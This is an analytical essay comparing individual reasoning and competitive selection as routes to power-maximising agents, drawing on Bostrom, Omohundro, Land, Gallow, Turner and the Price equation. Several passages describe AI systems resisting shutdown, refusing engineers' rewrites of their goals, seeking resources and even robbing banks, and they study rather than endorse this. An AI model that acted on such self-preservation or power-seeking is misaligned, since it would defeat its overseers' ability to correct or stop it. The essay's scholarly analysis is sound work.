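# Individual reasoning and competitive selection as routes to agents without values

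## Two arguments that agents will end up without values

In philosophy and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about what it wants. People are agents, and perhaps so are firms and some computer programs. A system wants an outcome if it steers towards it across many circumstances, whether or not it feels anything. Writers on the long-term future are mostly concerned with agents far more capable than today's, such as superintelligent machines or uploads, which are digital copies of human minds. Some of these writers have concluded that such agents will end up caring only about power and growth, and they give two arguments. One is that a single agent will work out that power serves any purpose. The other is that, among many competing agents, those that spend their resources on anything other than power and growth will fall behind.

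### Ends and means

A *final value*, or end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental value*, or subgoal, is something it wants because it helps to get something else. (Much of the literature uses "terminal" for "final" and "goal" for "value".) Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives the example of a shopper who wants chocolate. The shopper has to drive to the supermarket to get it, and so pockets the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. The shopper no longer has a reason to drive or to carry the keys. The keys haven't changed, but they have lost their value because all of it came from the chocolate.

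This suggests a rough test, which is to ask whether the agent would still want a thing if it led to nothing further. Plastic fails the test. If Anyone Builds It's *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* points out that humanity makes plastic because it is useful, not out of a deep love of manufacturing it. Fun and delicious food pass. Survival is a mixed case, because most people want to stay alive both for its own sake and to finish their projects. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that a machine could lack the human attachment to life and still protect itself, because it is more likely to achieve a future goal if it is around to work on it.

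Evolutionary writing often uses "goal" both for what an agent wants and for what explains its existence, which are different things. Anthony Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, holds that every agent's one real goal is to exist and that everything else is a subgoal. His example is an apple tree, whose genes persist because its juicy fruit gets people to look after it. But an apple tree grows the same apples whether or not anybody tends it. It isn't steering towards anything, so it has no final values in the sense defined here, even though we can explain why apple trees are common.

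### The argument from reasoning

Bostrom gives the examples of a machine that wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that wants to calculate the digits of pi, and one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. He chose these goals because they are so far from anything a human would care about. All three machines would still have a use for energy, raw materials, better technology, greater intelligence and their own continued operation. This is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different ends will want many of the same means. Bostrom credits pioneering papers by Stephen Omohundro, who had written of "basic drives" in advanced AI systems.

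Even an agent with modest goals can have reason to acquire many resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps going if it gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them. An agent that cared only about its home planet would likewise have reason to gather matter from elsewhere to build defences and computers to plan with.

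"Power" will do as a short name for all these general-purpose means. With it, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent has some final values and reasons well about how to achieve them.
2. Power helps to achieve almost any final values that it might have.
3. A sufficiently capable agent sees this, and so pursues power whatever its final values are.
4. An agent that would pursue power whatever its final values were has no need of any particular ones, and on reflection it lets them go.
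5. So a sufficiently capable agent comes to want only power.

The agent described in the conclusion is a *power-maximiser*, which wants growth and resources for their own sake. A shopper like this would want the car keys but have no interest in chocolate or in anywhere else the car could go.

Instrumental convergence covers the first three steps of the argument. The fourth, in which the agent drops its original ends, goes beyond it, and Bostrom doesn't take that step. He pairs convergence with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. In his view, the pi-calculating machine gathers vast power and still aims to calculate digits of pi.

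The best-known writer to go further is the philosopher Nick Land. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack quotes a passage in which Land claims that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Pollack thinks it is beyond dispute that different goals share some means (to read *Hamlet* one must first learn to read), but calls the claim that there are no other real purposes "more audacious". Land argues for it from history, saying that nature has only ever produced ends through the overgrowth of means. Appetite might be an example, since it began as a way of keeping animals fed and people now cook elaborate dinners for pleasure.

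Self-knowledge is another way to fill in the same step. Suppose a machine acquired its goal of making paperclips by accident during training, and is intelligent enough to find this out. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay that draws heavily on Land, calls it implausible that a mind could be reflective enough to defeat every rival yet never notice where its goal came from. On this version, the agent stops treating paperclips as a final goal because it has learned that the goal was an accident.

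### The argument from selection

Berglas gives the simplest version of the other argument. Suppose several superintelligent machines are all making paperclips. A random event or programming error causes one of them to lose the paperclip goal, leaving it with nothing to do but keep itself in existence. It no longer spends resources on making paperclips. Over time it becomes better at existing than the other machines, and eventually it displaces them.

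The general form needs a little vocabulary. *Selection* is change in the make-up of a population because some kinds of member grow or copy faster than others. *Fitness* is the rate at which a kind of agent increases its numbers or resources in a given environment. Then:

1. A population contains agents with different final values, and agents tend to pass their values on to their copies or successors.
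2. Resources are scarce, and whatever an agent spends on other ends it cannot spend on growth.
3. So agents that spend on other ends grow more slowly than agents that spend on growth alone.
4. Agents that spend on growth alone are present from the start or turn up sooner or later, and nothing holds them back.
5. So the population comes to consist, almost entirely, of agents that spend on growth alone.

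Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gives an early and careful statement of the argument from competitive selection, eight years before his paper on instrumental convergence. He imagines uploads that can hire out their own mental functions, for example by paying for time on a specialised arithmetic program to do their accounts. Some uploads prefer to do such things themselves because they enjoy them, but this makes them less efficient, and they lose ground to those that hire. He thinks the outcome would be the same even if the fitness-maximisers began as a small minority. He also thinks it wouldn't take a freak error to produce them, since some people alive today would surely, as uploads, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if that increased their fitness.

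The conclusion can come true in two ways, both of which Bostrom counts as being outcompeted. Agents with other ends may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive indefinitely, even without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because it diverts resources that could have gone to worthwhile purposes.

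### What changes, and how many agents it takes

In the argument from reasoning, an agent that wanted paperclips reasons its way to wanting only power. The argument from selection is about the mix of agents, which can change without any agent reconsidering anything. In Berglas's story, most of the machines make paperclips until they disappear, and the one that stopped did so because of a fault.

The two arguments also need different numbers of agents, and one is enough for the argument from reasoning. The clearest case of unlimited resource acquisition in Bostrom's 2012 paper is a superintelligence with no serious rivals. This is a form of what he calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which need not be a government. Rivals complicate the case, because an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach.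 The argument from selection doesn't apply to a solitary, unchanging agent. It needs a population with at least two kinds of member, something scarce for them to compete over, and time. The members don't need any insight, since even bacteria undergo selection.

So either argument could succeed where the other fails. A lone machine might reason itself into abandoning its ends without any competitors. Or every agent in a large population might keep its ends forever, and power-maximisers might still become the majority as the others dwindled. Objections to one argument also don't automatically apply to the other. For example, an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its present final values, known as *goal-content integrity*, which bears directly on whether a mind will drop its ends but much less on which minds will be numerous.

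In practice, people mix the two arguments. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is a current example. It concedes that pure reason cannot compel a mind to adopt any particular end, and argues instead from selection, claiming a "systematic Darwinian advantage" for goals that involve intelligence and keeping options open. But of the five burdens it lists for a highly capable paperclip-maximiser, only one mentions competitors. Three concern what goes on inside a single mind, which must keep the concept of a paperclip coherent while its understanding of physics is transformed, go on treating paperclips as final after learning how it came by the goal, and resist modifications that would make its motives more adaptive. The essay connects these to competition by treating them as disadvantages that a rival aiming directly at power would avoid. Land also mixes the arguments. According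 to *Book review: Xenosystems*, which discusses a collection of his writings, he thinks an agent that declines to reflect on its values is choosing stupidity, and also that it will probably lose "if it comes to a fight".

### Three things "valueless" can mean

Strictly speaking, a power-maximiser does have a final value, namely power. People who say that the future may belong to agents "without values" could mean any of three things.

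- *A power-maximiser*: an agent with no ends beyond power.
- *An agent with worthless ends*: it wants something other than power, such as paperclips, but nothing that humans see any point in.
- *An empty world*: a world that contains no being whose welfare matters.

Power-maximisation, an empty world and pointless projects like making paperclips can each occur without the others. In one of his gloomier scenarios, Bostrom describes workers who spend all their time on drab, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output. Suppose these workers are conscious and want nothing except growth. Then they are power-maximisers, but their world is not empty, because they can suffer and it matters whether they do. They also don't want growth for the sake of some further pointless project.

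Suppose the machine that counts sand on Boracay existed on an Earth otherwise much like the present one. Its goal would be worthless by human standards, but it would not be a power-maximiser, since it would give up everything it owned for a reliable count. The people on the beach would still have lives that go well or badly, just as they did before it arrived.

A world could be empty without having either of the other features if unconscious machines went on restoring paintings, looking after libraries and searching for cures for diseases after every creature capable of feeling had died. Many humans would admire those ends, and none of the machines would seek power for its own sake, but nobody would be left to see the paintings or be cured. Bostrom calls a world with no one whose welfare has moral significance an "uninhabited society", however intelligent and intricate its machinery.

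Both arguments, as given above, lead only to power-maximisers. Getting from there to an empty world requires another premise, such as that consciousness uses up resources and contributes nothing to growth that machinery using fewer resources couldn't supply. The gap is easy to miss because the terms combine separate things. Bostrom calls the agents that lose the competition "eudaemonic", which covers agents that have kept both their consciousness and their hobbies, though an agent could lose either one and keep the other. Paperclips usually come up in discussions of instrumental convergence, where the worry is that a machine with a worthless goal will gather enormous power and keep that goal.

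A world without humans in charge, or without biological humans at all, need not be valueless in any of these ways. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which disagrees with him about much else, also separates the claim that humans will stop being central from the claim that the universe will be void of value.

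### The guard, the parents and the children

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a further distinction that helps to separate such claims, between *labour*, the *values that direct the labour*, and the *thing valued*. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' concern for their children directs it, and the children are the thing valued. In most jobs today, all three largely involve the same person, who works to earn a living and is the main beneficiary. This makes it easy to assume that someone who loses the work loses everything else too.

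Carlsmith uses the distinction between values and labour to clarify what does and doesn't worry him. He expects that biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work, but machines might still trade, build and fight on behalf of human values, and bring back the proceeds for people to spend on what they care about. He finds this picture strange and suspects that values and labour may not be so easy to separate. But the distinction lets him isolate the harder question of whether some values are at a disadvantage because of what they are values *for*, even when the labour serving them is as good as any other.

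The household can lose any one of the three while keeping the other two. If the parents replace the guard with an unfeeling machine that does the job equally well, the source of the labour has changed, but the children are as safe as before. If the parents stop caring about the children and send the guard to protect a warehouse, the directing values have changed, but the children still exist and can still be harmed. If the children are gone but the guard patrols the empty house every night on the parents' orders, the labour and the values remain, but the thing valued is missing.

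The argument from reasoning is about whether the values that direct a single agent survive its own reflection. The argument from selection is about which values end up directing most of the labour. A machine taking over a human's job is not by itself an example of either.

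## Why an agent that reasons about means keeps its ends

The argument from reasoning begins with a list of things that almost any agent could use. Most later lists come from Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He calls the items "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro's running example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he sorts its drives into four groups. It protects itself, because it can't win games if it is unplugged. It acquires resources, such as computing power for its search and money for chess books and tutors. It becomes more efficient, because each improvement takes resources only once but helps for the rest of its working life. It also improves itself, which includes studying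 its own design and writing down its goals explicitly. Omohundro thinks such a robot might break into computers and rob banks, because its goal gives it no reason not to.

He describes what the robot wants with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the robot wants it. The robot picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture, Omohundro uses an example to explain why a machine would come to behave this way. He imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will waste time and energy travelling in circles, and an agent that noticed the same fault in itself would want to fix it. Bostrom thinks the pressure to be consistent is weaker. An agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little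 if it never meets anyone ready to exploit them, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. Most adults have a reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to. His own list of convergent instrumental values has five items:

- Self-preservation. For software that can copy itself, this may only mean that some copy continues, and not any particular machine.
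- Goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to serve its present ends in future if it still has them.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, though only where there are decisions left to make. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and digests part of its brain.
- Technological perfection. Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants. What counts as better depends on the agent, and handloom weavers had good reason to oppose mechanised looms.
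- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

Goal-content integrity is the most important item on the list here because it gives an agent a reason to keep its original ends. The argument from reasoning requires an agent that works out the value of power and then gives up those ends.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose an agent with utility function U is considering a switch to another one, U′. If it keeps U, it will follow plan A, the plan that produces the most expected U. If it switches, it will follow plan B, the plan that produces the most expected U′. It has to decide using the values it has now, so it compares the plans by how much expected U they produce. Plan A produces the most by definition, so switching cannot increase expected U, and it reduces it unless plan B is equally good for U.

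This also applies to a switch towards power. In a hypothetical case, a machine that wants paperclips expects to gather 1,000 tonnes of steel and turn it all into about a billion clips, at roughly a gram each. Its engineers offer to rewrite its goal so that it wants only to own as much steel as possible. The rewritten machine would put nothing into clip-making equipment and would end up with 1,500 tonnes, but it would make no clips. The rewrite would be a great success by the standard of the new goal, but the machine would refuse it because it judges the offer by its present goal.

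The machine would accept some rewrites, because some would result in more clips. If the new version would gather 1,500 tonnes of steel and use only a share of it for clips, that share has to be more than two thirds. The machine would therefore accept a desire to own steel if the new version would still make 1.2 billion clips.

The fourth step of the argument from reasoning goes wrong here. The machine would pursue power whatever its ends were, but in each case it would do so because of those ends. Shoppers who drive to the supermarket need their car keys whether they want chocolate or soap, but it doesn't follow that someone who wants nothing from the shop needs them too.

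This argument applies only to final values. Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent will change its subgoals all the time as it learns more. For example, a paperclip machine that discovered a better alloy would immediately stop seeking steel. The argument also assumes that the agent has the same plans available whether or not it changes its final values. That assumption can fail when other agents see its goals and treat it differently because of them, and both Omohundro and Bostrom list situations in which an agent would then change its own final values.

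### Paperclips and forests

Even if agents with different ends want the same means, their behaviour as a whole need not converge. Suppose one machine wants paperclips and another wants forests. Both build power stations and better computers, guard against sabotage, and seek to expand into space. Bostrom expects that once self-reproducing probes exist, an agent could colonise much of the reachable universe by building and launching a single successful probe. For a long time the two machines might acquire and use resources in almost the same way.

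Then one of them turns its planets into paperclips and the other covers its planets with soil and trees. They compete for the same means but still have different ends, so each would treat the other's finished work as raw material. The first would fell a forest to get at the ore beneath it, and the second would melt down paperclips to make irrigation pipes.

The two machines would probably start to act differently earlier than this, while they were still gathering resources. The paperclip machine would lose little it values by clearing an old forest to make room for solar panels, but the forest machine would be destroying some of what the panels were meant to serve.

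But the time for using the resources may never come. Suppose a machine's stock of resources doubles every year, and it can convert the stock into paperclips only once, on a date it chooses. No date is best, because waiting another year would always give it twice as many clips. If it always waits, it makes none, which is the worst result by its own standard. Such a machine would behave exactly like a power-maximiser forever, while still wanting paperclips.

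The puzzle depends on endless exponential growth, which physics doesn't allow. Nothing travels faster than light, so a spreading civilisation's resources grow roughly as the cube of time, like the volume of an expanding sphere. Bostrom adds that cosmic expansion will eventually carry everything else out of reach. Suppose there is also a small yearly chance, h, of losing everything. The expected stock after t years is then proportional to t³ multiplied by the chance of surviving that long, and it peaks at about t = 3/h. The machine should therefore start making paperclips after about 3,000 years if the yearly risk is one in a thousand, or after about three million years if it is one in a million.

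This calculation treats the conversion as a single event. A real agent could make paperclips while continuing to expand. Omohundro expects an agent to divide its resources so that the last unit spent on each activity adds the same amount of utility. A power-maximiser has no other goal to balance against expansion.

The worry about postponement can be answered, but the answer offers little comfort to people living near the machine. An observer could watch the machine gather resources for thousands of years without being able to tell whether it wanted paperclips, forests or simply more resources. Bostrom's warning requires only that people stand in the way of the gathering, and it makes little difference to them what the resources are for.

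### Where the premises fail

The case for goal-content integrity has three premises: the agent's ends concern the future, it can foresee what changing its goals would do, and it judges the outcome by its present ends. None of these premises holds for every possible agent.

Some ends barely concern the future. A program that cares only about making the best move in the current position has no reason to care what it will want tomorrow. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to stop and invent better technology, because that would delay the milk. Other ends concern the agent's own goals. Omohundro imagines a utility function that measures how long the utility function stored in the machine is set to zero. An agent with this function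 would best satisfy it by overwriting the stored function with zero.

In a stranger example from Gallow, an agent wants to press the left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing it changes the agent's goal to pressing the right-hand button, and pressing that one changes the goal back. If the agent protects its goal, it never presses the left-hand button, whereas if it lets its goal change, it alternates between the two and gets half of what it wanted. The derivation fails here because the only act that achieves the agent's goal also changes it.

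Foresight fails more often in practice. Omohundro notes that designers may leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. Such an agent could alter its goals without noticing while speeding up its own code. He expects capable systems to study themselves carefully before making changes for this reason, but that prediction is about systems that already know the danger. People are in a worse position. Bostrom suggests that we often let our values drift because we don't know precisely what they are.

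The third premise is the most disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the ends it has. An agent that drops an end no longer has it, so there is no moment when it fails to take the means to an end it holds.

One commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argues that AI systems will plausibly have self-preserving preferences. The commenter gives these the form E[Σ V_t0(s_t)], in which the agent adds up the value of the world's state at each time t but always uses V_t0, the values it has at the start. Such an agent now gives a low score to any future in which it wants something else. The commenter expects people to build agents like this because humans are roughly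 like this, and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that aren't.

That seems right, but it makes whether an agent protects its goals depend on what kind of preferences it has, which rationality alone doesn't settle. Still, the kind that leads an agent to protect its goals seems like the natural one for any agent with long-term projects. If a machine's goal is to make paperclips, losing that goal would reduce the number of paperclips just as a factory fire would, so it would be odd for the machine to guard against only one of them.

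### What the formal work shows

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the best-known early proof of convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Roughly, they measured a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, on average across many possible goals. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep more options open.

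Shutdown is the simplest case. Suppose that shutdown leads to one final state, staying on allows a choice among three others, and each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Staying on is then best for three goals out of four. The theorem applies to agents that act optimally, and the counting works only if we have no better idea which goals an agent is likely to have.

Gallow also supposes that we know nothing about an agent's desires, draws them at random from all the possible ones, and asks whether the agent is more likely to choose one act than another. He finds that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, having more choices later, and preserving its own desires. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources as such.

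Gallow also objects to inferring that an agent will probably seek power from the claim that power would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. A superintelligent machine might face fewer drawbacks in seeking power, but a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so Gallow thinks we can't assume the drawbacks are small while claiming to know nothing about the machine's desires. Elsewhere, he notes that two of the biases he identifies have opposite effects on power-seeking. There are more plans that begin by gaining options, which favours them, but such plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He says he has no idea which effect is stronger in a given case.

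How far this applies to real agents depends on how the desires are randomly drawn. Most of the desires in Gallow's space are arbitrary scores attached to entire possible worlds, and neither parents nor programmers produce agents with desires like these. Gallow accepts that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do it, but sets the point aside. An agent that wants to build something large over many years has an obvious use for materials, whatever is true of randomly drawn desires.

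Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Convergence arguments rest on the claim that certain means promote almost any goal, so they require an account of what promoting a goal is. Promoting a goal could mean making it more probable, or fitting it in some other way. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the dangerous forms of convergence.

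*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, the paperclip machine and the forest machine could reasonably disagree about whether a chip factory is more power than a million square kilometres of rainforest. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that controlled everything would have both the factory and the rainforest, and we wouldn't need to compare them.

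None of this supports the argument from reasoning. The evidence that agents will seek power depends on their goals and circumstances. Gallow rejects most of Bostrom's list but confirms the item that counts against agents giving up their ends.

### Nick Land's case against separate ends

Land would say that this discussion starts from a false premise, that ends are something an intelligence holds and protects. In *Against Orthogonality*, he writes that Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes.

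His historical claim, that every end began as an overgrown means, may well be true. Pollack finds it plausible that altruism, justice and loyalty all began as adaptations that helped our ancestors to pass on their genes. But his response is that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose whatever goals he likes, and he might choose to love his neighbour. Land's premise is awkward for Land as well. If a means can grow until people want it for its own sake, then it has become an end, and there are more ends than the drives. Somebody who cooks an elaborate dinner for pleasure wants the dinner, whatever appetite was once for. (Training might turn an AI system's subgoals into ends in a similar way, but that would be a fact about how the system formed, and not a conclusion it reached by reasoning.)

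The same goes for a machine that discovers it acquired its goal of making paperclips by accident. It can ask whether dropping the goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is no. To be troubled by the accident, it would need some other value that conflicted with having a goal acquired that way.

Land has a better argument in another essay, *Will-to-Think*. In a familiar thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he can foresee the killings and opposes them, which is an example of goal-content integrity. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also revise his values in ways he can't anticipate, since only a mind that had taken the pill could follow the reasoning. If he refuses, he trusts something above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. But if he gives reasons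 for that trust, he relies on intelligence to defend it. Land concludes that refusing is self-defeating, and that the growth of intelligence has a stronger claim on us than any particular value.

This does expose a gap in the derivation, which assumed that the agent could compare the two plans. It may even be stronger than Land's critics allow, because an agent can gamble away its ends in pursuing them. Suppose a pill would make the paperclip machine ten times as productive, but with only a 30 per cent chance that it would still want paperclips afterwards. If it stopped wanting them, it would make none. Taking the pill triples its expected output, so it should take it. If it then meets four more such pills, it should take each one, provided it still wants paperclips. By the end, its expected output is 243 times the original, but the chance that it still wants paperclips is about a quarter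 of one per cent.

But the machine takes the pills to make more paperclips, so it would much prefer a version with a 90 per cent chance of leaving its goal intact. Land considers only two options, swallowing whatever it finds or staying as it is, but the machine could also look for a slower way to become more intelligent, or try the pill on a copy. The story also gives no reason to think that minds that lose the old goal will want power or intelligence in its place, when some might want forests. And trusting intelligence as a guide to the right thing doesn't settle what the right thing is.

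A believer in objective morality could try to fill that last gap by arguing that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom allows that such facts may exist. But by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means, and he thinks an agent could have that skill in full while lacking the ability to grasp them. Even if he is wrong, an agent that discovered morality would presumably end up wanting what is good, rather than wanting only to grow.

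Land predicts that minds that protect their values will lose to minds that don't. This prediction is the argument from selection again, and it could be true even if no mind ever had a reason to take the pill.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives Land more credit than most. In *Book review: Xenosystems*, she argues that he refutes the simple view that intelligence just serves the values humans already have, because thinking has to elaborate and modify those values before they apply to the real universe. She develops her own position in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, where she calls orthogonality a bad metaphor.

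The forest machine illustrates her point. It starts out wanting forests, then learns some ecology and has to decide whether a plantation of identical pines counts, or a forest with no animals, or a perfect simulation of one. Its original goal may not settle this. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a similar case, in which an agent that changes its picture of what the world is made of has to translate its goal into the new terms. The machine may end up wanting something its builders wouldn't recognise. But it got there by asking what a forest is, and no possible answer would count a large area of empty land as a forest.

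## How selection changes a population's values

Selection can change a population's values even if no agent gives up its own. If music lovers own half of a society's wealth and their wealth grows more slowly than everybody else's, they will later own less than half, and a smaller share of the total will be spent on music.

### What selection requires

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. Selection changes a population's values only if differences in growth depend on those values and last long enough to add up. If music lovers and paperclip machines grow equally fast, for example, their shares of the population stay the same.

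The resemblance that selection requires doesn't have to come from reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where each version was similar to the one before it. Google Chrome added features such as tabs and pop-up blockers, users switched to it, and Microsoft eventually dropped Internet Explorer for a browser based on the same technology as Chrome.

None of the conditions involves reasoning. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate. As Hendrycks points out, a gene for kindness to all cubs wouldn't last long among lions, but its disappearance doesn't require any lion to want more descendants. Intelligent agents could be outcompeted in the same way even if they understood what was happening. An agent that pays for an orchestra every year might calculate exactly how fast its share of the world's wealth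 is falling, but it isn't making a mistake if an orchestra every year is what it wants.

Goal-content integrity makes selection on values easier. Selection can only build on differences that last, and an agent that protects its final goals will also want its copies to have them. A population of such agents would pass on its values far more reliably than human parents do. So goal-content integrity is the best objection to the argument from reasoning, but it also supports a premise of the argument from selection.

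### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the two ways in which a population's average can change. Applied to values, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the share of an agent's income that it spends on ends other than growth. z̄ is the average of z across the population, counting each agent in proportion to its wealth, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over some period.
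- w is the factor by which an agent's wealth grows over the period, and w̄ is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is negative if agents that spend more on their ends tend to grow more slowly.
- Δz is the change in an agent's own z, or the difference between an agent and its copies. E means the average.

The *selection term*, Cov(w, z)/w̄, covers changes in which agents hold the wealth. The *internal-change term*, E(wΔz)/w̄, covers changes in the agents themselves.

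Suppose a population has two lineages with equal wealth. The reinvestors put all their income into growth and grow by 3 per cent a year. The spenders spend a tenth of their income on music and grow by 2.7 per cent. The average share of income spent on music falls from 5 per cent to about 4.993 per cent in a year. Neither lineage has altered its habits, so the selection term accounts for the whole change.

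If the spenders decide at the end of that year to halve their music budget, the average immediately falls by about 2.5 percentage points through the internal-change term. Selection would take about 370 years to lower it by the same amount.

The argument from reasoning is only about the internal-change term. A lone agent has no other agents to differ from, so the selection term, which is a covariance, is zero, and any change in the agent's values has to be internal. According to the argument from selection, the selection term will be negative, which could be true even if the internal-change term always stayed at zero.

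Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, calls the Price equation the most fundamental theorem of evolution, partly because it assumes so little. It is essentially a mathematical identity, true of any trait in anything that we can follow through time. Because it is so general, it shows where a change took place but not why. The selection term includes luck, so it would be negative in a year when lightning happened to burn down several of the spenders' factories.

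The selection term also depends on growth relative to the rest of the population. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, imagines a gene that saves its whole species from extinction. Every member benefits equally, so the gene does not become more common. Similarly, agents that spent resources deflecting an asteroid would save their rivals too, and would then grow more slowly than any rivals that hadn't contributed.

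Real cases often involve both terms. One example is the spread of agriculture, which Assadi describes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. The deaths belong in the selection term and the switches to farming in the internal-change term. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, so Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if they could.

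The internal-change term therefore includes much more than reasoning. It also covers copying errors, persuasion, and gradual drift in what an agent cares about. Changes an agent makes to its own values to keep up with rivals count too, even though competition motivates them.

### Learning what grows and learning what one wants

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model both kinds of change in a population of two lineages whose environment has just shifted. One lineage already has the behavior that produces the fastest growth under the new conditions, while the other still has the behavior that suited the old ones.

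If behaviour is fixed, the population can adapt only as the better-suited lineage takes over. The rarer that lineage is at the start, the longer this takes, with no upper limit, and if it is absent the population never adapts. But if the other lineage can learn and pass on what it has learned, the expected time stays within a fixed limit however rare the better-suited lineage is, and the population adapts even if nobody starts with the right behaviour. Selection also weakens as the two lineages become more alike, so in the long run learning accounts for nearly all of the adaptation.

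Internal change is much faster than selection, but this strengthens the argument from reasoning only if learning moves behaviour towards whatever grows fastest, as Lo and Zhao assume. An agent that wants music has a reason to learn better ways of earning money, but no reason to stop wanting music.

Their model of learning towards the wrong target is a closer match. In it, a faulty standard guides learning, so an agent that tries out more variants of itself settles on the wrong behaviour faster. Selection can eventually correct the population because it depends on actual growth, but the correction may be slow. An agent devoted to music is in a similar position if growth is the measure of success. Its learning makes it better at producing music, so any pressure towards pure growth has to come from selection.

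### Two lineages over the long run

If the reinvestors' wealth keeps growing at 3 per cent a year and the spenders' at 2.7 per cent, compounding continuously, the spenders' share of the total falls from half to 1 per cent in about 1,530 years.

The amount of growth matters more than the number of years. Whenever the reinvestors have grown by a factor of X, the spenders have grown by X to the power 0.9, however fast they grow. For the spenders to fall to 1 per cent, the reinvestors have to grow by a factor of about 90 billion billion. Digital minds that doubled every day could do this in just over two months if they had enough resources.

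They might not find them. Suppose growth stops once the reinvestors' holdings have grown a thousandfold, which takes about 230 years at 3 per cent. By then the spenders' holdings have grown about five-hundredfold and make up a third of the total. If everyone's holdings are secure, the spenders can keep that third for as long as they like.

Bostrom argues that fitness-maximisers would win even if they began as a small minority. He is right about the direction of change, but it takes a lot of growth for a small advantage to make a tiny minority dominant. If the reinvestors start with a millionth of the wealth, they need about 4,600 years to reach half, and starting with a tenth as much adds about 770 years. If growth stops after a thousandfold expansion, they end up with about two millionths of the wealth.

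Hendrycks says that selection depends on the number of generations, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. But a population that only grows can't go through nearly that many, because a thousandfold expansion takes only about ten doublings. Millions of generations are possible only if new members keep replacing old ones. This happens when companies replace one version of a program with another, but it wouldn't happen among agents that never died and never gave up what they owned.

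The example also assumes that growth rates stay the same whatever the mix of agents. When they depend on the mix, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection, the rarer kind may have an advantage. A further assumption is that spending a tenth of one's income reduces one's growth by a tenth. This simplifies the relationship between spending and growth, which economists study with theorems about which investors survive in a market.

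Finally, z measures what agents spend, which can differ from what they want. A paperclip machine that saves everything for later has a z of zero and grows as fast as any power-maximiser. So even if selection removed all spending on other ends, some remaining agents might still have such ends and be waiting to act on them. The argument works only if agents with other ends cannot or will not wait.

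### A falling share is not extinction

In the version with endless growth, the spenders' wealth grows to nearly a billion billion times its original size while their share falls to 1 per cent. They could then buy far more music than at the start. Bostrom counts both this outcome and extinction as being outcompeted, although the two are very different for the spenders.

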